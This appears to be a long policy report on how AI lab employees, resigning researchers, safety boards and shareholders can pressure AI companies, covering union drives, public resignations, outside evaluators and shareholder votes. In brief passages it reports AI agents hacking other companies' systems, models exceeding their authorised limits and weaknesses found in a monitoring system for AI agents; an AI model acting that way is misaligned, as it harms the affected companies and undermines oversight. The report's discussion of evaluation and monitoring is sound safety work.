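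Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediator. On 12 November the unions applied for a ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. Google would be legally required to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The vote had not taken place by early December.

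Even a clear victory may not give the union a say over military contracts. Steinhorn (2026) writes in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that management argues staff may negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay, but not over which technologies they work on. Semafor also describes British law as limiting a union's influence to things like working conditions.

The organisers have discussed "research strikes", in which staff would keep their jobs but stop making significant improvements to products such as Gemini. Staff would lose less this way than by resigning, and they could end the strike if Google made concessions and resume it if Google went back on them.

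### When executives sign too

The largest collective action of 2026 targeted the US government. In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, staff from across the industry published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, in case the world ever needs them.

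The letter soon had 1,224 signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed on the first day. The total later rose to 1,386, which one signatory guessed was 8–10% of all employees at the leading laboratories. Based on the LinkedIn headcounts, the share was probably closer to 5%.

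Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Their support made it more persuasive in Washington, but the letter was a poor test of employees' bargaining power because it contained no demand that their employers give anything up.

Events in September came closer to a test. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the dangers of AI, staff at several laboratories urged their executives to pause development. Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down if its rivals did too. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis quickly agreed with it. No company committed to slowing down alone, and executives worried that an agreement between companies would break competition law.

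*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes that employees make the agreement instead of the companies. US competition law is more lenient towards unions than towards companies. For example, OpenAI's managers might say they must build a model that is harder to monitor because Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's employees could then ask Anthropic's employees to strike if Anthropic did so, and neither company would need to fear being beaten by the other. The post says that some deals of this kind might be on the edge of legality.

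It also makes the bolder claim that good researchers hardly need legal protection. If a dozen of the best threatened to leave, their company would want to negotiate, and firing dozens of them would be a publicity disaster.

OpenAI's conduct in October suggests that this protection has limits. The company fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were hard to replace, since they were the lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring how AI models reason, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers reply that they followed the working norms of the time, and they worry that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute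 their dismissals in open letter*.

They addressed their open letter to OpenAI's directors and to several of its safety bodies, including the Mission Advisory Council. A safety board would need this kind of alliance, but they wrote the letter after they had lost their jobs. There seems to be no public case in which a large group of employees threatened to leave because their company had overruled its safety board. The 2019 petition at Google opposed a member of such a board.

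### Who is leaving, and why

Researchers move between AI companies constantly, and the companies plainly care about it. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten of them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports how many people each of four laboratories hired for every one who left:

| Laboratory | Period | Hires per departure |
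|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | about 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | about 2 |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 |

A company that hires 22 people for each one it loses can easily replace a few who resign on principle. This is harder for DeepMind, which has also lost some of the people it would least like to lose, including John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, and 13 of the 29 authors named on the AlphaFold2 paper.

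Yet Google signed the Pentagon deal while its position in this market was getting worse. One reason may be that most of those who left had other motives, so executives had little reason to think refusing the deal would keep them. Current and former staff told Nolan about generous offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some researchers also disliked the shift from open-ended science to products.

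Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, but it was also growing very fast and preparing to list its shares. OpenAI had signed a Pentagon deal of its own, so these moves can't all have been protests.

Some people certainly left over ethics. Staff told Fortune (2026) that a bruising internal fight over defence contracts was among the laboratory's troubles. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that the BBC spoke in October to several people who had recently resigned or were about to. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who left, made her reasons public. But a company that loses people every week to higher pay elsewhere can't easily tell how many are leaving over its ethics, unless those people say so together.

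### Shares that make it harder to leave

When Belfield wrote, newcomers to AI could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and shares. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average pay in shares alone at about $1.5 million per employee for 2025. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the most sought-after researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars to a company.

Employees usually receive their shares in stages, often over four years, and lose any that have not yet "vested" when they leave. Someone with $3 million in unvested shares would therefore give up $3 million by resigning on principle. That loss would make her resignation strong evidence that her objection is sincere, but it also makes her less likely to resign.

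Unvested shares are much less of an obstacle for an employee who is moving to a rival, because a rival that wants her badly enough will replace what she loses. The shares therefore discourage her from leaving the industry more than from changing employers, which makes her threat to leave weaker when the whole industry is doing what she objects to, as with the Pentagon's terms.

Before a company lists on the stock market, its employees have a strong reason to stay and to avoid a scandal that might lower the share price. After the listing, once they are free to sell, those with enough vested shares can afford to leave. Anthropic's staff may reach that point fairly soon, since its shares began trading in November 2026, though they might still hold enough shares to want the price to rise.

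### Will AI replace the people who might leave?

This influence depends on companies needing their researchers. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so the laboratories may soon need fewer researchers. Astral Codex Ten's post warns that AI could start making researchers obsolete as soon as next year, and that researchers may never have this much bargaining power again. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can claim that automation has made them replaceable too.

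Suppose, with invented figures, that a walkout by 200 researchers would delay a company's next model by six months, and that each month of delay would cost the company $500 million. L is then $3 billion. If AI systems could take over most of the researchers' work and cut the delay to one month, L would fall to $500 million. The researchers would lose five-sixths of their power even though their convictions hadn't changed.

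However, the remaining experts may matter more. If AI systems do everything except decide which results to trust and which experiments deserve a huge amount of computing power, losing the few people who make those decisions would delay everything else. If 20 of 30 such people left, the company might be unable to train its next model, however much code its AI systems can write. Thirty people can also agree on a plan more easily than 2,000 can, but a company can afford to pay 30 people very large sums to stay.

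The hiring figures don't yet show a fall in demand. Zeki found that research and engineering employment across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022, and by far more at OpenAI and Anthropic. But these are averages over several years, and AI has taken over much of the work only recently. Companies may also be hiring now for jobs they expect to automate later.

The argument that employees' power will grow is reasonable while AI still does some important part of the research badly. It fails once AI can do the whole job, because experts are then no longer a bottleneck. Nobody knows how long this period will last, and people inside a company may find it hard to tell when it has ended.

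A company that expects to need its researchers for only another year or two can promise them a great deal now and withdraw those promises later, as Google withdrew its weapons pledge. Employees who still have bargaining power would therefore do better to ask for something that will last after they lose that power. DeepMind's staff have requested an independent oversight body, which would meet this condition only if the company could not close it once the researchers had become replaceable.

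## What does one employee's public resignation achieve?

Losing one employee has little effect on a company with thousands of staff, unless she is one of the few who are very hard to replace. An ordinary employee's public resignation has influence only if outsiders learn something from it and act, or if colleagues take up the complaint.

Jacob Coxon, whom a former colleague called a "normal researcher", resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Within a week, the heads of several leading AI companies had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. His resignation probably caused some of this, but much less than the timing suggests.

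### Coxon's warning

Coxon, who was 27, worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he thought it was more open about safety. He tried what Hirschman calls voice before choosing exit. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he took his worries to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety job there, but decided that even safety work would make him complicit in the race.

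He announced his resignation on the social network X. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.) He said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were privately frightened.

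He didn't see his two employers as equally bad. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, in his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood them but felt they must get there first because no rival would be as careful.

The post had over 115 million views when he spoke to Axios the next day. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he acknowledged he was not revealing any secrets. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would later, under pressure. In a WIRED interview quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI. He accused Anthropic of taking part in the race, not of breaking any rule.

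### What he gave up

Coxon's resignation was a costly signal, though it cost him less than some headlines implied. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Anthropic's employees must stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares in a company that was preparing to list at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

Sceptics often dismiss talk of extinction as marketing, because it makes the product sound powerful, and employees with shares gain if that impresses investors. Coxon's sacrifice gave him a particularly good answer to this suspicion, since he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. Axios contrasts him with other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably with vested stock.

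But he kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked for much longer. Those shares make his criticism of OpenAI more believable, because he would lose money if people acted on it, but in principle they make his criticism of Anthropic, a close rival, less believable. Yet he said in interviews that Anthropic was the more responsible of the two, which a shareholder hoping to profit from OpenAI's success would be unlikely to say.

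He also became famous, which can be useful. He probably didn't plan on this, since earlier posts much like his had reached a small fraction of his audience.

Coxon's sincerity doesn't show that he is right, since sincere people are often mistaken. He saw up close at work how fast models were improving, but his work qualified him much less to judge the chance of human extinction. One senior Democrat in Congress told Axios anonymously, "I think he's wrong."

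### The colleagues who stayed

Coxon's central claim was about what other people in AI companies believe. One resignation is poor evidence for that claim, because in a company of thousands somebody will probably leave in alarm eventually, whatever the rest think.

Coxon's colleagues supplied better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation (in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is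 Not Okay*).

An example with invented numbers shows why the replies mattered so much. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that most of Anthropic's senior safety staff share Coxon's fear. She thinks the chance that at least one employee would eventually resign as he did is 90% if most of them share it and 60% if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the resignation raises her estimate only from 30% to 39%. Suppose she also thinks the chance that three safety researchers would publicly back him is 20% if the fear is widespread and 2% if it isn't. Their replies then raise her estimate from 39% to 87%.

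Hubinger, Marks and Benton kept their jobs and shares, so they did not make the sacrifice Coxon made. Their statements are credible instead because they were awkward for their employer. Few companies want a senior scientist to say, shortly before a stock market listing, that there is no plan for the main danger of their product.

How awkward they were depends on the company, though. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, so his staff may have felt fairly safe agreeing with Coxon. At a company that punished such remarks, the same reply would have been stronger evidence, and far fewer people would have dared to write it.

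### From the post to the accord

Politicians reacted first. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI. House Republican leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four days left in session before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres.

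On Saturday 12 September, while staff at several laboratories were pressing for a pause, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, sets out its three steps:

- Every leading AI company gives independent evaluators permanent access, like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
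- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards that limit how fast they advance.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, starting with agreements that suit everyone, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. Amodei promised that the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. He also made clear that pacing meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm that they had done so. It did not mean halting training.

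The other chief executives answered the same day. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators on similar terms, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump dismissed the concerns. Both men still signed the White House accord on 29 September.

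Coxon kept campaigning, and on 5 October he testified to New York's city council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who wanted to pass several bills on AI. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear after Menin's office warned them they could face subpoenas. One of the bills would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone could deploy them in the city.

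### Would the companies have acted anyway?

Amodei gave two main reasons for his essay: AI systems were increasingly able to improve themselves, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Coxon was not one of the reasons, but that proves little by itself, since a chief executive would be unlikely to credit a man who had just accused his company of gambling with people's lives.

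The companies' statements and actions before September are more informative. In June Anthropic called for the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI (Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*). That same month Amodei argued in another essay that governments should be able to block the release of a model. In late July Altman said that developers might have to slow down voluntarily (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026), and that month Amodei signed the employees' letter on pacing.

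Congress, too, was already scrutinising Anthropic. On 2 September, six days before the resignation, Casar (2026) wrote to Amodei about incidents in which Anthropic's own models had exceeded their authorised limits. He called the company's earlier answers insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs. He was therefore already a critic of Anthropic when he backed a pause a week later.

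The plan for an industry standards body is the clearest example of something Coxon did not start. Talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already under way when he resigned, but reports of them appeared on 14 September, six days after his post, so readers could easily have connected the two. The talks grew out of an essay that Hassabis published in July, according to CNN, as cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

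There is even less reason to credit Coxon's resignation for the accord. Its signatories promised to keep their models from hacking into systems, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects that promise to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Those incidents would have troubled the White House even if Coxon had not resigned.

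The pledge of permanent evaluators is more likely to have been an effect of the resignation. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had already examined part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, but permanent access on this scale was new. Amodei may have had the idea for months, but that week was a good time to announce it because 100 million people had read that his company was irresponsible. The publicity also made it a very bad time for Altman to refuse to match the pledge.

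Coxon probably had more effect on when the companies spoke and how quickly they agreed with one another than on what they proposed. That is still an achievement for someone who had been at Anthropic for four months. Warnings about AI incidents had been accumulating all summer, and he made it harder for executives to keep waiting.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic has carried out its part of the plan, with some qualifications. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees now had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a difficult negotiation. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published because they feared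 leaking trade secrets.

Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may publicly disagree with a removal as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic took out. METR therefore has less than the complete editorial freedom that Amodei's promise suggested, but the terms are a reasonable compromise and give it much more freedom than most safety boards have.

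METR is so far the only evaluator on these terms. SecureBio, for instance, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, so future management could pick more lenient ones.

METR published reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November. The October review, which criticized the company's monitoring, came out only five days after the access announcement, so it would be rash to attribute it to Coxon's resignation.

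At OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses. The work was useful, but a three-week visit is much less than Altman had promised.

The rest of Amodei's plan has hardly begun. The standards body has not been set up, and the accord's deadlines have not arrived. It is also not obvious that anyone has slowed down. In October Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed ways in which Anthropic's conduct did not fit its rhetoric, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a remark that nobody "can do safety from second place". Mowshowitz reprints Amodei's long reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In it, Amodei admitted some mistakes and said that the computing deals were ordinary business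 from before the essay. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money, such as withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June.

Those were real sacrifices, but Anthropic made that one before Coxon joined the company, and a promise to pace development should be visible in the company's later actions.

Outside evaluators can't control how fast a company develops AI. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that they cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, including a requirement to fix what they find. METR, an outside evaluator, has excellent access but cannot make Anthropic delay a model, which puts it in much the same position as a well-informed safety board without legal power.

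### Resignations that changed less

Before Coxon, the more senior Jan Leike also left with a warning. Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. His post drew 6.1 million views, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Eleven days later, OpenAI formed a safety committee of directors that included Altman. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could continue the same research.

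Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left on 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI and biological weapons, and that he planned to study poetry. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that he also described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". About a million people saw the letter in two days, but an executive who was moved by it would not have known which decision to change.

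Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week over a much more specific issue. She wrote in a New York Times essay that she had left on the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT (*AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*). Anybody could understand her objection and check whether OpenAI had acted on it. But the tests had already begun, and one researcher's departure could not threaten the potential revenue from advertising.

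David Robinson's resignation in October 2026 had less visible effect than Coxon's, although it came only weeks later, when journalists and politicians were already interested in the subject. Perhaps a warning is less newsworthy once someone else has given it. This comparison leaves out Chloé Bakalar, an AI ethicist who departed in August 2026, because she made no protest when she left.

Seniority doesn't explain why Coxon reached so many more people, since Leike and Sharma both outranked him. A precise demand doesn't explain it either, since Hitzig had been far more specific. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon had not said what to do. This was a little unfair, because his thread, as translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, did mention agreements between American laboratories and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable, though only in a few lines near the end.

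Timing probably mattered a lot. When Leike left, few Americans had strong feelings about AI companies. By September 2026, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and most people opposed having one nearby. AI agents had also broken into other companies' systems over the summer. Lichtenberg argues that the public was by then ready for a frightening message, which it had not been in 2024.

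He also suggests, less flatteringly, that people came to find the warning plausible partly because they kept seeing it. Economists call this an "availability cascade". Such a cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, and a small accident, such as who shares a post first, may start it. If so, someone who did everything Coxon did might reach only a few thousand people.

The other obvious difference was that named colleagues supported Coxon. He had also given up shares that he could have had by waiting. With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. Coxon reached a large audience, but he did not control the remedy. He had suggested that a ban on improving models might be necessary, and Amodei responded with evaluators and a plan that let Anthropic keep training.

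### What a safety board could use

A safety board usually has the opposite problem from Coxon's. It can say exactly what the company should do, but hardly anyone listens. If Anthropic had had a board that publicly asked for resident evaluators and specified what the company could remove from their reports, journalists could have compared the October terms with the board's request. Instead, they could compare the terms only with Amodei's own promise.

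The board would need to have such a recommendation ready. Four days passed between Coxon's post and Amodei's essay, and a board that meets every three months would have missed that period. The board would do better to keep an up-to-date public list of recommendations the company has not carried out, so that a reporter can find it on the day someone resigns.

Board members can also do what Hubinger did and say whether a departing employee's account is accurate, if their contracts allow it. They should be more credible than a colleague if they own no shares and don't depend on a manager. They will be most credible if they have sometimes told the public that a critic was wrong.

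A company's managers may also hear of the problem before anyone resigns. Coxon went to his bosses first. An employee with the same worries could go to a safety board instead, if she knows it exists and trusts it not to report her. The board might then raise the matter without naming her, and the company would keep a researcher it would otherwise lose.

A board can't sensibly wait for an employee to resign on its behalf, because the employee gives up a job and outsiders have few ways to compensate her. One of the New York bills would give whistleblowers part of the fines that AI companies pay after a reported violation. Coxon reported no violation, so he would have received nothing even if that bill had been law.

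## What can shareholders do at listed and at private AI companies?

Shareholders elect the directors, a legal power that employees and most safety boards lack. If a safety board persuaded enough shareholders that the company was taking a foolish risk, the shareholders could replace the directors who had ignored its advice. But shareholders have not yet passed a proposal on AI at any of the largest technology companies. At Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceX, the founders can outvote all the other shareholders.

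### From a private word to a sale

The mildest thing an investor can do is talk to the company. Big fund managers regularly meet directors and executives, and someone who manages 2% of the shares can usually get a meeting. A company can make concessions in private without looking weak, but outsiders don't learn what the investor asked for or whether the company kept its promises.

A shareholder proposal is a short, public resolution written by an investor. The company prints it in the papers it sends out before its annual meeting, and shareholders with voting rights vote on it. Most proposals ask for a report or a new policy. Almost all are non-binding, as the law firm Fenwick notes, so the directors may ignore a proposal even if a majority votes for it.

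Voting against a director is more threatening. At Alphabet, a nominee who fails to win a majority must offer to resign, though a committee of directors then reviews the offer. Fund managers seldom vote against a director over a single issue, because a director who is wrong about AI may be good at the rest of the job. At Meta's 2026 meeting, every nominee received at least 82% of the votes (Barchart, 2026).

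The most drastic step shareholders can take is to sell their shares, which Hirschman calls exit. If enough investors sell, the share price falls, which hurts executives who are paid in shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. But the buyer gets the seller's vote and may care less about safety. Index funds can't sell over a safety dispute because they hold every company on a given list.

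### How a proposal reaches the ballot

In the United States, shareholder proposals depend on the SEC's Rule 14a-8, which requires a listed company to include an eligible investor's proposal in its voting papers. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, this spares the investor the expense of contacting all the other shareholders. An investor qualifies with as little as $2,000 of shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one.

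The company can leave a proposal out for certain reasons, such as that it concerns ordinary business decisions. It can also refuse to include a proposal again if it won less than 5% of the vote on its first attempt, less than 15% on its second or less than 25% on any later one.

Shareholder proposals are usually advisory because state law makes the directors responsible for managing the company. A resolution ordering them to delay an AI model would probably be invalid, so investors make requests instead. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) calls it an open question whether Delaware law allows even advisory proposals on subjects other than corporate governance.

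An advisory proposal can still give an investor bargaining power. The company often prefers to avoid a public vote, so it may offer to do part of what the investor wants if she withdraws the proposal. The SEC believes many investors file proposals for this purpose, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescission Of Rule 14a-8* (2026).

### What the SEC changed

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to leave a shareholder proposal off the ballot asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed, and it typically went ahead only if they did, as Jones Day's *SEC Upends No-Action Letter Review Process For 2026 Proxy Season* (2025) describes. Apple asked to leave out a proposal on AI from the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions. The staff turned Apple down in January 2024, so its shareholders got to vote on the proposal.

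The SEC has since withdrawn in three steps:

- **17 November 2025.** The staff stopped judging almost all exclusions. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, they would reply that they did not object.
- **14 August 2026.** The staff stopped replying at all, as announced in the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026).
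- **16 September 2026.** The SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to make such a rule. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) says state law and each company's own rules would then decide whether investors can put proposals on the ballot.

The public had until 20 November to comment on the SEC's plan to rescind Rule 14a-8. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) describes approval as likely and predicts strong opposition, possibly in court. The rule will probably still apply to the annual meetings of spring 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026).

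A&O Shearman found that companies behaved much as before in the first season without a referee. Investors sued six of them for leaving out shareholder proposals, though such lawsuits had been rare for decades. One of the six, AT&T, agreed to include a proposal from New York pension funds soon after the funds sued.

Amazon's record is less reassuring. In 2025 it tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed with it on five and investors withdrew three, so four reached the ballot anyway. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot, as Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) reports. (Glass Lewis advises investors on how to vote.)

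Investors are also filing fewer proposals. In *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, Mishra (2026) counted 275 environmental and social proposals in the first half of 2026, down from 482 a year earlier. Investors withdrew 20% of these, compared with 27% in 2025. Mishra suggests that some investors now negotiate privately before filing, and that companies have become less willing to bargain because they expect to win the vote. Private negotiation would be fairly good news for a safety board with shareholder support, but companies' reluctance to bargain would be bad news. It is hard to say which matters more because nobody can count private deals.

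### The votes on AI

The AFL-CIO proposed that Apple report on how it uses AI and what ethical guidelines it follows. The proposal won 37.5% of the vote in February 2024. That December, about 36% of Microsoft's shareholders supported a proposal that the company report on how it obtains the data it trains AI on.

Support has been much lower since then. According to Glass Lewis, average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta was 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. The table shows some individual results, taken from Glass Lewis and, for Alphabet, from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. A dash means no comparable figure for 2025.

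| What investors asked for | Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan to meet climate goals despite AI's energy use | Amazon | 20.1% | 18.4% |
| The same | Alphabet | 8.2% | 7.3% |
| The same | Meta | – | 6.9% |
| A report on the risks of misusing data to train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 12.2% |
| The same | Meta | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| A report on AI-generated misinformation | Alphabet | – | 9.3% |
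| Formal responsibility for AI for the directors' audit committee | Alphabet | – | 3.7% |
| A report on AI's use of water | Alphabet | – | 1.5% |

None of the proposals in the table that came up in both years lost as much as two percentage points, so the latest fall in the average probably reflects unpopular new proposals more than investors changing their minds. The much bigger drop between 2024 and 2025 is harder to explain this way. Mishra gives several reasons for the long decline in support for social and environmental proposals generally, including better disclosure by companies and some investors' fear of a political backlash.

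One of the unpopular proposals asked Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers, which would have been a kind of safety board. Glass Lewis reports that the proposal received 0.001% support. Support that low may mean the proposal never appeared on most shareholders' voting forms, so the figure is a poor guide to what they think of safety boards.

Most shareholder proposals fail, whatever their subject. Only about 7% of those voted on in 2026 won a majority, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026), and by the end of June no environmental or social proposal had done so.

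### What the companies did afterwards

The companies have conceded very little after these votes. A fifth of Amazon's voting shareholders asked in 2025 how it would meet its climate goals, and investors had to ask again a year later. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all recommended voting against the request, saying they already disclosed enough.

Microsoft published another yearly report on responsible AI after its 2024 shareholder vote, but it had promised those reports before the vote. Apple signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI five months after its shareholder vote. Other developers had signed them a year earlier, so the government probably influenced Apple's decision more than its shareholders did.

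In June 2025 Alphabet settled a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties. It agreed to create a risk and compliance committee of directors and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. Alphabet created the committee in October 2025 and later cited it when opposing the proposal on AI oversight. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts the committee as a concession to that proposal, made before the vote. The lawsuit had nothing to do with AI safety, but it changed how Alphabet's directors oversee risk, which none of the AI proposals has done.

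Some withdrawn proposals might have been successes, because investors can withdraw a proposal in return for a promise from the company. By Mishra's count, investors filed 18 proposals on AI across the US market in the first half of 2026, and 13 reached a ballot. He does not say how many of the other five the companies excluded and how many the investors withdrew.

### Axon's shareholders and the Taser drone

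At Axon, a safety board's work led to a shareholder vote. Open MIC, a non-profit that organises investor campaigns about technology, filed a proposal for the company to stop developing the Taser drone and drop plans to sell it. In the proposal, Open MIC cited the concerns of the AI Ethics Board's former members, the board's vote against the pilot and the nine resignations. It argued that Axon had exposed itself to lawsuits and damaged its reputation by ignoring its own safeguards.

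The vote was due at the annual meeting on 31 May 2023, about a year after the resignations. The proposal received 13.67% of the vote, according to PRI, a network of investors that promotes responsible investment. Open MIC notes that Axon has one class of shares with one vote each, so the proposal failed because most investors didn't want to stop the drone, not because founders held shares with extra votes.

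They had hinted at this earlier, when Axon's shares rose on the day it announced the product. The proposal may also have lost some votes because it was worded as an instruction to abandon a product. Investors are usually more willing to ask for a report, which leaves the decision to management. The vote gave Axon little reason to change its plans, and the company bought a drone maker that July.

The case still shows how a board without legal power can reach shareholders. Open MIC could quote the board's objections because the members had published them. If they had resigned silently, investors would have had no vote count or expert criticism to cite. Talking to investors privately would be riskier for both sides, because a board member who told a fund manager about an undisclosed danger might be helping her trade illegally.

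### Why Alphabet's outside shareholders can't win

Many technology companies have dual-class shares, which give founders more votes per share than other investors. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. Insiders own almost all of the Class B shares, which make up 6.9% of all shares but have 58.9% of the votes.

Suppose a proposal needs more than half of the votes cast, and insiders, who cast a fraction f of them, all vote against it. To pass, it needs more than 0.5/(1 − f) of the outside investors' votes. That threshold is 50% if insiders cast no votes, 62.5% if they cast 20% of the total, and about 83% if they cast 40%. Once insiders cast half of the votes, the proposal can't pass even if every outside investor supports it.

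At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes on each proposal. If all Class B holders voted, they cast 8.36 billion of these, a fraction f of about 0.68, and outsiders cast the other 4.01 billion. A proposal needed 6.19 billion votes to pass, which is 154% of the outsiders' total, so outsiders could not have passed one on their own.

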